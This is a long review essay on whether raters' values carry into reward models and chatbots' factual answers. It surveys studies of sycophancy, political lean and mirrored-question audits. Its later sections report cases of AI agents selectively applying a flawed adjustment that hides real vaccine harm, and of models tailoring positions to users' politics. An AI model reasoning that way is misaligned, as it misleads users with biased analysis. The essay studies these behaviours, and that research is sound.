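Agreement is also the right response when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues took the user's accuracy into account. An AI grader sorted each user's claims into categories such as valid, invalid and contested. It also scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user). The grader's verdicts matched those of human judges on about 92 per cent of test items. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

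| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Factual, contested | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

These effects are small, and the two answers were equally agreeable in 40 to 70 per cent of comparisons, depending on the dataset. On factual claims, all three groups of raters had a weaker preference for agreement when the evidence was contested than when the user was right, as we would expect if they were partly rewarding accuracy. The main breakdown has no figure for false factual claims, which would be the best test. On moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most when the grader thought the user was wrong, but that judgement may depend on the grader's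 own values.

The preference for agreement also varied with the stakes. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 points when little depended on the user's claim to 2.9 when a lot did, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. Raters who use values only to decide how much evidence to require could well produce the fall in HH-RLHF, because endorsing a doubtful claim does more harm when more depends on it. We can't tell from either change what raters were thinking, because users may have been right more or less often when the stakes were high.

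In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a standard test of truthfulness and a podcast about health fads, and most of the rest from GPT-4. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowd workers, who were not the users, then chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

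These workers had no need to please the user, and the questions were factual. Some may have found the false answer convincing, and others may have already believed the misconception and so rewarded an answer that agreed with them. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires a conviction. A worker who has always believed a diet myth is like the mistaken rater in the minimum-wage example, who gives the wrong rating but would be happy to learn the truth.

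People may also reward agreement without noticing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants trusted agreeable chatbots more and rated them as less biased. These participants were users, but raters who sincerely try to choose the more neutral answer could also reward agreement if the answer that fits their views looks neutral to them.

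### Raters whose politics are known

A large study of perceived slant gives some evidence against that worry. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes how 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. If people called an answer slanted only when they disagreed with it, Democrats should have found the models roughly neutral.

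Party still made some difference. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people, especially Republicans, saw less of a leftward slant. Recognising a slant also doesn't mean disliking it, since a Democrat may notice that an answer leans her way and still prefer it. The topics mostly involved trade-offs between values that facts cannot settle, so the study provides evidence about opinions but very little about factual answers.

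In an article from Stanford's business school, Hall, one of the researchers, suggests that companies could make their models more widely trusted by measuring users' perceptions and adjusting to them. That seems reasonable for questions of value. For a disputed fact, it could give users' convictions a direct role in the answer, because an accurate answer may look slanted to people who wish it were false. The article acknowledges that even basic facts can be up for debate.

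The best-designed test with factual claims comes from *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022), by Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, in which crowd workers judged whether politicians' statements were true. The researchers began with older data from 200 American workers. These workers, especially the Republicans, had a slight tendency to overrate statements from their own side. Because workers overrated statements in general, the average worker was more accurate about the other side's statements. Draws and colleagues also cite earlier research in which workers' political background was the main bias affecting their judgements.

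To test patterns they had seen in the older data, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 302 new American workers. They compared each worker's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. On a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true), workers rated statements 0.33 too high on average. But the researchers found no evidence that a worker's errors depended on whether the statement came from the worker's own party.

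This is real evidence against the idea that raters favour their own side. The researchers calculated that their sample gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a small effect. Still, Soprano concludes only that the data leave the question open, and two features of the design also call for caution. A third of the politicians' statements came from Australia, where the American workers had no party of their own, so including them could dilute an effect confined to American politics. A speaker's party is also a poor guide to whether a worker welcomes a statement, since politicians of both parties make many uncontroversial statements.

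The same workers also rated how much they liked each speaker, and these ratings did predict bias. The more workers liked a speaker, the more they overrated the statement, and they underrated statements by speakers they disliked. Liking may capture a worker's attitude better than party membership does. This finding is consistent with values playing a direct role, but it does not establish that they do. Workers rated the speaker and the statement in the same task, so some may have liked a speaker more because the statement seemed true. It can also be reasonable to trust a politician who has been honest before.

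More contrary evidence comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes written by language models with notes written by people. It grouped raters as left, neutral or right, based on political leanings inferred by X's rating system. Raters across the political spectrum found the AI-written notes more helpful on average. So people who disagree about politics can still recognise some of the same qualities in a factual text. But an average over all notes could hide a tendency on each side to prefer notes that correct the other.

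Two of the three studies of raters' politics concern facts, but their participants judged politicians' statements and correction notes rather than chatbot answers. The third, the slant study, used chatbot answers, but mostly on matters of opinion. The preference datasets contain factual and moral claims, but the analyses of them did not compare raters' choices with the raters' politics. None of these studies or analyses included people of known politics choosing between two chatbot answers to the same factual question, so any estimate of how often raters' convictions decide such choices is a guess.

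### Unstable ratings and shared conditions

Raters may not always have a settled view for an answer to match. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which the same person sometimes scored very similar material more than once. In PRISM, 20 per cent of 683 of these pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a score of 63 and then 85 when a chatbot agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

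The corresponding figure for PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a request was, is 36 per cent. This overstates the problem, because more than half of those pairs of scores compared requests that actually differed in harm. Among the 281 pairs where the requests meant the same thing, the scores still differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater had given clearly different scores to an identical answer. They classified 25 as showing no real preference and 14 as preferences the rater had made up on the spot. Four looked like mistakes, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. The inconsistency is measured, but these explanations are largely interpretation, inferred from the content and the scores. The researchers propose that developers check ratings for consistency before training on them, but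 acknowledge that nobody knows whether this would produce better reward models.

They found that raters' ideology and other characteristics explained little about who was inconsistent. Ideology could still have a substantial effect on ratings, because a committed rater who always rejects the claim about minimum wages is perfectly consistent. Random inconsistency also does not cancel out a conviction that other raters share. If half the raters chose at random and the other half always chose the answer that suited a shared conviction, that answer would be chosen 75 per cent of the time.

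The inconsistency in PluriHarms was also partly systematic. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent ones, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. However, these were judgements of harm, and judgements of factual accuracy may not shift in the same way.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, by contrast, offer only a plan for testing their hypothesis about stress, which is that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Their argument also covers what happens when raters share working conditions and so tend to make the same errors. If $N$ raters work in groups of $n$, and the correlation between the ratings of people in the same group is $\rho$, they provide only as much information as

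$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about 48. The correlation of 0.1 is purely illustrative, as nobody has directly measured it among people who rate chatbot answers.

Correlation between ratings makes their average less reliable but doesn't by itself bias it. Shared political views could make the average both less reliable and biased. If a vendor recruits most of its raters from a region where people hold similar views on immigration, a thousand of their ratings of an answer on immigration may be little more informative than a few dozen, and they may all lean the same way. A developer could measure this by giving the same comparisons to raters from several vendors and checking whether raters from the same vendor agree with each other more than with everyone else.

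## Do raters' convictions carry over into trained models?

If a vendor's raters all lean the same way on immigration, a model trained on their choices may lean that way too, but it may also have done so before anyone rated its answers. Researchers have found a left-leaning tendency in reward models and in finished language models, and they can shift a model's stated opinions a long way with one-sided training data. None of the studies below shows that raters' convictions changed a model's answers to factual questions, mainly because none measured both the convictions and the answers.

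### Reward models and matched political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for a political lean in reward models. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write TwinViews, a dataset of 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that a woman should have the right to choose an abortion, and the right-leaning one is that abortion should be illegal.

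They then scored the statements with three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements higher rewards on average. The lean was stronger in the larger models, but the three also differed in training data and methods.

Ordinary preference data reward helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness all at once, so the researchers next trained reward models on truthfulness alone. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of small open language models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used four datasets:

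- SciQ, which consists of science questions.
- FEVER, which consists of claims drawn from Wikipedia.
- TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers.
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study.

The training rewarded true statements over false ones and did not use anyone's preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers also removed the few political examples they found, which made up about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other datasets. Left-leaning statements still got higher rewards on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

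A regression estimated how much the reward for a right-leaning statement differed from the reward for a left-leaning one. The main effect, before any adjustment for topic, was −0.516 for the public models and −0.050 for the truthfulness-trained ones, where a negative number means a left lean. Adding the published adjustments for some of the topics gives these totals:

| Topic | Public reward models | Truthfulness-trained models |
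|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both groups of models gave right-leaning statements on taxation higher rewards than left-leaning ones. The truthfulness-trained models also did so on the death penalty, but had almost no lean on the minimum wage.

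The main effect is about ten times as large for the public models, but this doesn't show that raters account for the difference, because rewards have no fixed unit and the public models also differ from Pythia in their design and pretraining. A fair comparison would require training the same Pythia models on ordinary preference data, which Fulay and colleagues did not do.

Their result shows that a left lean in a reward model does not by itself show that raters caused it, because a similar lean appeared when no raters were involved. Raters may still have added to it.

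The result is also weak evidence about factual claims. Most of the statements are policy positions, and no study could establish that abortion should be legal or that taxes should be lower. Even in the more factual pairs, the two statements rarely contradict each other. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for clean energy distort the market. Both could be true, so a higher reward for one doesn't mean the reward model is wrong about the other.

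### Where else a lean could come from

Preference training adjusts the odds a model already gives each answer, so a lean can come from those original odds or from the rewards. If a model gives the left-leaning answer 60 per cent of the time before preference training, and the reward model scores both answers equally, the trained model will still give that answer 60 per cent of the time. The lean then comes entirely from the original odds, which depend on the pretraining text and any earlier fine-tuning.

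Pretraining can also affect the rewards, because developers usually build a reward model by adapting a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored variations of "Freedom".

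Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely disappear. Models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many. The original language models had the same difference before any reward training. This is good evidence that identical ratings can produce reward models with different values. But preferring freedom to love is not a left-wing or right-wing position, so the study doesn't explain the political lean that Fulay and colleagues found.

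Research on political questionnaires suggests that pretraining is not the whole explanation either. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) placed base models, which have only been pretrained, close to the political centre and their instruction-tuned versions further left. The estimates for base models were very uncertain because their answers were poor. Instruction tuning also usually includes training models to imitate example answers, so a shift during this stage need not come from raters' choices.

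The evidence on model size is mixed. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models leaned further left, and the larger Pythia models usually did too. But *Only a Little to the Left* found that size had little effect among open instruction-tuned models.

A lean could also arise **if one side's claims are true more often**. In one SciQ question, for instance, the correct answer was that human actions are the main cause of recent global warming. A reward model that learns this may also give higher scores to statements in favour of climate policy, because the two often appear together in its pretraining text. A lean limited to the facts would be accurate, and removing it would make the model worse, but knowing the cause of warming is not enough to decide what governments should do about it.

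The pattern across topics also counts against this explanation. The truthfulness-trained models leaned much further left on labour unions than on climate change, where we would most expect a link between science and one party's claims. The researchers had removed the climate questions they found, which may have weakened that link, but this would not explain why the models leaned so far left on unions.

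Style could also explain the lean. If false statements contain "not" more often than true ones, and right-leaning statements do too, a reward model could give right-leaning statements lower scores because of that word. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simpler program that used only sequences of up to three words. Its scores had a similar lean when it was trained on facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so wording probably explains the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its scores had no clear relation to the lean, though the program could have missed subtler differences in style.

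Ordinary preference data have the same weakness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced several biases in reward models to features that differed between the chosen and rejected answers in their training data. To correct them, it added pairs in which the answer with the suspect feature was rejected. A developer could do the same for politics by adding pairs in which the rejected answer is more congenial but has weaker evidence.

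Developers' choice of training data affects the opinions a model expresses even before preference training begins. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two popular collections of example answers. With WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, neutrality hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. Developers generally choose these collections to teach a model to follow instructions rather than to give it opinions.

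Raters can still influence a model indirectly. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which had been trained partly on people's preferences, so a developer who trains a model on them may be copying the convictions of raters that another company hired years earlier.

### Before and after preference training

Bhatia and colleagues also measured what preference training adds. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. They took models that had already learned from example answers and trained them on two standard preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with three algorithms.

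They concluded that preference training changed the models' stances little or not at all. That conclusion seems too strong. With UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 27 percentage points under one algorithm and 20 under another, though by only 1 under the third. On abortion, no stance changed by more than 13 points.

On abortion, immigration and climate change, all three algorithms made the answers less neutral and at least slightly more supportive. This could be a shift to the left, but because "support" is the left-leaning stance on all three topics, it could also be a general tendency to speak well of whatever the user asks about. These figures are also weak evidence about human raters, because an AI system supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback.

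The researchers suspected that the data contained little that would change the models' stances. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed more in tone, length or writing style, which fits Lambert's view that the preference stage mostly shapes style. So they made a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supporting answer always labelled as preferred, and others with all the labels reversed.

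A developer would get labels like these from a pool of committed raters who all took the same side. With direct preference optimisation, labels that favoured immigration shifted the model strongly towards supporting it (0.53 out of a maximum of 1). Labels that opposed immigration moved the model only part of the way, because it had started with few opposing answers. PPO, which trains against a separate reward model, had almost no effect with either set of labels. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for departing from the earlier model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts.

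So raters' convictions could carry over into a model's opinions if those convictions consistently decided the ratings and the developer chose settings that allowed them to affect the model. The experiment doesn't show whether this also applies to factual claims, because the researchers excluded factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is.

The May 2026 study *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* covers 15 values and eight versions of three open models, and it includes tests of factual answers. Whenever the rejected answer in a preference pair expressed the target value and the chosen one did not, the researchers swapped the labels so that training always rewarded the value. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, hardly changed. TruthfulQA scores varied more, falling by an average of 5.6 for the Llama base model and rising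 by an average of 4.2 for its instruction-tuned version.

This is mildly reassuring, since it shows that a developer can reward a value without making a model worse at answering questions in general. But the values were traits such as empathy, humour and honesty, and becoming more empathetic need not change a model's answer about the minimum wage. A general knowledge test would also be unlikely to reveal a bias that affected only a few disputed subjects. In addition, the training sometimes had little effect on how often models expressed the target value. In the instruction-tuned models, training alone raised the share of answers that did so from just under 3 per cent to about 4 per cent.

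The same paper cites a less reassuring study of such traits, published by Lujain Ibrahim and others in *Nature* in April 2026. Models trained to be warmer made more errors on factual tests, including one on medicine. Preference training had improved InstructGPT's truthfulness, so the effect on accuracy evidently depends on what the training rewards. None of these studies compared answers to politically disputed factual questions before and after preference training.

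### Models trained on liberal and conservative ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of raters' politics. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group.

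The copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The two sets did not differ significantly in toxicity. The AI grader that scored them agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time.

The raters' politics therefore seem to have made a small difference to how the models wrote, but this may only reflect how strictly each group rated. Conservatives rated the same kinds of answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, so they may have applied that label more readily. A model trained on the liberals' stricter ratings could learn to show more emotion even if both groups valued it equally.

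The comparison also did not hold everything else fixed. All the answers came from one shared set, but each had only about three raters on average, so the liberal and conservative training data must have covered partly different answers. The two groups contributed equal numbers of ratings but may still have differed in age or ethnicity. The study did not measure whether the models' factual answers were correct.

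### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would train separate models on different groups' ratings, as Ali and colleagues did, using answers to factual questions. Researchers would write pairs of answers to several hundred questions on which expert reviews agree about the strength of the evidence. The better-supported answer would please the left on half of the questions and the right on the other half. Democrats and Republicans of similar age, education and knowledge would rate the same pairs under the same instructions. The researchers would then train one copy of the same language model on each party's ratings, and repeat the training several times to distinguish the effect of the raters' party from chance differences between runs.

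Both copies would have the same pretraining, example answers and developer. Any real link between the facts and one party's claims would affect both equally. If each copy's answers to new factual questions then leaned towards its own raters' party, the difference would have to come from the raters. The raters might hold mistaken beliefs rather than convictions, so the researchers should also ask them how probable they think each claim is.

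The last step would be to give both copies weak and then strong evidence for the same claims. If the copies still disagreed when the evidence was overwhelming, the raters' values would play something like the direct role in the models' answers. If they came to agree, the raters might only have had different thresholds, although a mild conviction would produce the same result.

None of the studies above ran this experiment. An AI company may have run it privately, since it would already have the raters and the models.

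Researchers could begin with the ratings alone, which are much cheaper than the training. Suppose 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans choose the answer that suits the left. About 390 independent ratings from each party would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Even a difference this small could be easy to see in the trained models, because preference training can amplify a modest majority among raters.

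## Can mirrored factual questions detect the influence of values?

Most people who want to know whether a model's answers are biased have no access to its raters or their ratings, so they can only question the finished model. They can ask mirrored questions, which are pairs of factual questions that match in form and strength of evidence but whose answers please opposite political sides. If a model confirms a claim that pleases the left but hedges on an equally well-supported claim that pleases the right, its answers may depend on more than the evidence.

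Questions about real subjects never match perfectly, so the test works best with invented evidence. In such experiments, several models gave different interpretations of identical data when the subject changed. The differences followed the models' prior beliefs, however, and nobody has shown that values caused them. The audits that AI developers publish mostly measure whether a model is equally polite and helpful to both sides, not whether values influence its factual answers.

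### Building a pair

Suppose a researcher starts with the question "Did the rise in the minimum wage reduce employment in this region?" A yes pleases opponents of minimum wages, who are mostly on the right. The mirrored question should also be about whether a policy did the harm its critics predicted, but the policy should be one the right tends to favour. The researcher could use "Did the cut in unemployment benefits increase poverty in this region?", because a yes pleases the left.

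The researcher then matches the evidence. Each policy might have five studies of similar size and quality, four of which found the harm. The consequences of error should match too, because a model may reasonably require stronger evidence where a mistake would hurt more people. If the two regions are equally large and both policies are up for renewal, then in either region a false yes would end a harmless policy and a false no would prolong a harmful one.

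The wording also matters, since some models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. The researcher can check for this by also asking each question in reverse. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, used reversed questions as one of five ways to prompt nine models about 24 political issues. A model that answers yes both when asked whether Russia was justified in attacking Ukraine and when asked whether it was unjustified is following the wording. The stance stayed the same across all five methods in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

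Reversing a question is difficult because two questions that look like opposites can have compatible answers. For example, Alali and colleagues paired a question about whether Palestinians are entitled to their land with one about whether Israelis are entitled to theirs, but a model can consistently say yes to both. Most of their 24 issues also involve value judgments, so the results mainly show the models' opinions.

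Given a good pair of mirrored questions, a researcher asks each one many times and compares how often the model says yes. A single pair could mislead for many reasons, so a serious test needs hundreds of pairs.

### Why a gap may be correct

A model's answers can also depend on research that came before the five studies. Suppose that research put the odds of harm at 1 to 1 for the benefit cut and 1 to 3 for the minimum wage, and the five studies multiply both odds by six. The odds are now 6 to 1 that the benefit cut did harm, a probability of 0.86, and 2 to 1 that the minimum wage did, a probability of 0.67. A model with an evidential threshold of 0.8 for both claims will assert that the benefit cut did harm but not that the minimum wage did. It will look left-wing, although it has treated the two claims in the same way.

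A model that says yes to both questions will get a perfect score despite asserting a claim that falls short of its own threshold. A model can therefore give equal answers because it is biased, or unequal answers because it reasoned well.

Using many pairs removes this problem only if the differences between the paired questions favour each side equally often, and there is no reason to expect that. Researchers also have to decide which claims are equally well supported. A researcher who overestimates the evidence against minimum wages will design a test that makes accurate models look biased.

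One way to avoid the problem is to keep the question the same and change who asks it. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk before asking about one of five topics. On abortion, GPT took a position and adapted it to suit every user, while Google's Gemma always refused to take one. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whoever asked. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most.

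The correct answer to a question about the climate does not depend on who asks, so any difference in the answers users receive is a fault in the model. But comparing answers across users detects only deference to the user. If a model had learned its raters' convictions and repeated them to everyone, the comparison would not reveal their influence.

### Three ways to control the evidence

If researchers restrict the test to questions on which expert reviews agree about the strength of the evidence, they can check the model's answers for errors as well as compare them with each other. Where the experts are nearly certain, the answers can also provide evidence about the role of values. If a model won't assert a claim with a probability of 0.99 but readily asserts the mirrored claim, a difference in thresholds is hard to defend. Where the experts are only fairly confident, researchers can't distinguish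 a higher threshold for one side's claims from a mild conviction against them, because both would produce the same answers. The expert reviews may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the model could repeat their conclusions and still misjudge a new study.

Researchers can also invent the evidence and swap the labels, as Kahan and colleagues did when they gave people the same table of numbers, labeled as being about either a gun ban or a skin cream. The evidence is then identical, but the model's prior beliefs about the two subjects may still differ, so researchers should ask separately what the data show and what is true. Only the answer about the data has to be the same under both labels.

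The most informative method is to vary the strength of the evidence and find the point at which the model begins to assert each claim. Let $O$ be the odds the model gives the claim before it sees the evidence, and let $L$ be how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds afterwards are $O \times L$. A model with threshold $t$ should begin to assert the claim when those odds exceed $t/(1-t)$, so it switches when the strength of the evidence reaches

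$$L^* = \frac{t}{(1-t)\,O}.$$

With a threshold of 0.8 and even prior odds, the model needs evidence with a strength of 4. If it starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, it needs a strength of 16. Keeping even prior odds but raising the threshold to 16/17, or about 0.94, would also increase the required strength to 16.

The switching point alone therefore can't separate priors from thresholds. The researcher also has to ask the model for the claim's probability before and after showing it the evidence. The table shows how to interpret the answers when two mirrored claims come with identical invented evidence and equal consequences of error.

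| What differs between the mirrored claims | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the probability before the evidence, and whatever follows from it | Different prior beliefs |
| How far the same evidence changes the odds | The side that a claim pleases affects how the model reads the evidence, as in the direct role |
| Only the probability at which the model begins to assert | Different thresholds, as in the indirect role, or a mild conviction |
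| The model never asserts one of the claims, however strong the evidence | A strong conviction, as in the direct role, or an extreme threshold |

The third row is ambiguous because, as with raters, a mild conviction and a shifted threshold produce the same pattern of answers. Stating the threshold in advance helps here too. A model told to assert only claims to which it assigns a probability above 0.8 breaks that rule if it asserts one side's claims at 0.6 and withholds the other side's at 0.9.

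Another difficulty is that training also shapes the probabilities a model states. Raters may have rewarded modest-sounding numbers on some subjects, and the model may not base its verdicts on the numbers it gives. The researcher should at least check that the verdicts change when the probabilities do.

Of the three methods, only varying the evidence can do much to separate the direct and indirect roles of values, and it requires probabilities and a stated threshold. Matching questions on expert consensus can reveal an extreme case. Swapping labels on a single set of data shows that the subject affects the answers, but not why.

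### The same data about vaccines and alcohol

The most detailed test of this kind is in Yang (2026), *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*. Yang gave 20,000 invented patient records to four agents, which are language models that can write and run code and choose their own analysis. Yang asked them whether an exposure caused cancer of the pharynx, which is part of the throat. The numbers were the same in every version, but the exposure was labeled as COVID-19 vaccination, alcohol or "exposure X".

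The data contained a real harm. An agent that adjusted for age, earlier illnesses and similar differences would find that exposure raised the odds of cancer by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. If it also adjusted for clinic visits and medication after the exposure, the estimated harm would shrink or disappear. Adjusting for these was a mistake because it can remove part of the effect the agent is supposed to measure.

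Yang set two other tasks with the same structure. In one, the agents looked for vote manipulation in an election that was labelled as American, Venezuelan or from an unnamed country. In the other, they estimated an attacker's chance of success in a conflict between China and Taiwan, between Turkey and Cyprus, or between unnamed states. With ten versions of each dataset and five runs for each agent and label, there were 1,800 runs.

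Before the experiment, Yang asked the agents to compare the claims without any data. All four answered that alcohol was more likely than vaccination to cause the cancer, and that manipulation was more likely in Venezuela than in the United States. Their conclusions followed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently attributed the cancer to alcohol but did not consistently attribute it to vaccination, although the records were identical. In the medical and military tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same yes-or-no answers regardless of the label, but it did not do so in the election task.

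This may be sound reasoning. Alcohol is a known cause of throat cancer and vaccination is not, so a sensible analyst should find the same data more convincing when they concern alcohol. But the agents also reported lower odds ratios for vaccination on average, and an odds ratio describes the records in the file, which were the same in both cases.

Yang then made a second set of medical data in which the exposure was harmless, but the mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. An agent that sincerely thought the adjustment suited vaccines better than alcohol should use it more for vaccines in both sets. An agent that chose whichever analysis fitted its beliefs should use it more for vaccines when it hid harm, and more for alcohol when it made a harmless exposure look harmful. The table shows how often each agent's final answer relied on the mistaken adjustment.

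| Agent | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccine | No harm, alcohol | No harm, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and, more weakly, Gemini 3.5 Flash switched as they would if they were motivated to protect their beliefs. Claude did so in only one direction. It often explained away harm from a vaccine but never ended up with a false finding of harm from alcohol. When the data contained real harm, it also ran about four times as many commands for vaccination as for alcohol after first finding the correct analysis (4.5 against 1.1). People who check only the results they dislike behave similarly. When the data contained no harm, Claude's figures were 1.5 and 1.7, a difference too small to mean much.

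Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems fair, but it is not yet evidence about values. Yang defines motivated reasoning as selectively using evidence to favour a conclusion that the agent's prior beliefs support, and he measured what the agents believed, not what they would prefer to be true. An agent may defend a belief about vaccines because nearly all the reliable text it was trained on supports that belief. The experiment also did not compare models before and after preference training, so it cannot show where the beliefs came from.

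To test for values, researchers would need labels that are equally plausible to the model but appeal to opposite sides. They could invent a housing scheme that nobody has studied and randomly describe it as a Democratic or a Republican proposal. The model might still rate one party's schemes as more likely to work, but the researchers could check for this first by asking it which party's schemes tend to work.

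Further runs with GLM-5.2 show why it helps to ask separately what the data show. The records were the same in two variants of the prompt. In one, Yang told the model that he wanted the total effect of the exposure. In the other, he also made clear that the clinic visits and medication came after the exposure.

| Instructions | Runs that blamed vaccination | Runs that blamed alcohol | Gap in the average odds ratio |
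|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Aim of the analysis made clear | 28% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Aim and timing made clear | 46% | 100% | 0.15 |

The gap between the estimates fell by nearly two-thirds, but the gap between the verdicts by less than two-fifths, from 88 to 54 percentage points. So the instructions corrected much of the analysis, but GLM-5.2 still tended not to conclude that a vaccine causes cancer. Some of that tendency could reflect ordinary caution about a surprising result, or a higher threshold for an accusation that might discourage vaccination. A stated probability and threshold would have helped distinguish these explanations.

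In these medical runs, GPT-5.6 Sol never based its final answer on the mistaken adjustment. Yang reports that it often applied the same analytical rule whether or not the results suited its beliefs. An agent can therefore have strong prior beliefs and still analyse the data consistently, at least on this task.

### Giving a model a motive

Psychologists often give people a reason to favour a conclusion and see whether their judgements change. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four such studies with ten models. In one of the original studies, some people learned where the parties stood on an energy law and that they would later have to justify their own party affiliation. These people moved towards their party's position. Other studies varied how polarised an issue seemed, or whether scientific information came with a political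 spin.

The human studies had 8,558 participants in total, and the replication collected 3,574 model responses. Pate and colleagues compared how the average answers of people and models varied across the experimental conditions, using a correlation that equals 1 when both sets of averages put the conditions in the same order. No model had a strong positive correlation with people in any study. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy study. Only three of the 22 correlations they could calculate were both positive and statistically significant.

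They could not calculate the other 18 because the models left too many questions unanswered, as Claude 4.5 Haiku did in all four studies. Declining to answer could itself be a form of bias if a model did so more often when one side's arguments were strong. The researchers found signs that the information in a prompt affected when models declined.

This is only weak evidence that models are free of motivated reasoning. A model has no party membership to justify, so the instruction that affected people may not have given it a motive. The researchers measured support for policies and ratings of arguments, which have no correct answers, and several of the models were small or old. They also tried to create the motive through the prompt, so they did not test whether a conviction learned in training affects how a model interprets evidence.

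Saloni Dash and colleagues instead assigned personas to models in their 2026 paper, *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*. Pate and colleagues describe it as one of two studies in which assigned personalities biased models in ways similar to motivated reasoning. That finding need not conflict with Pate and colleagues' own result, because they deliberately avoided assigning personalities.

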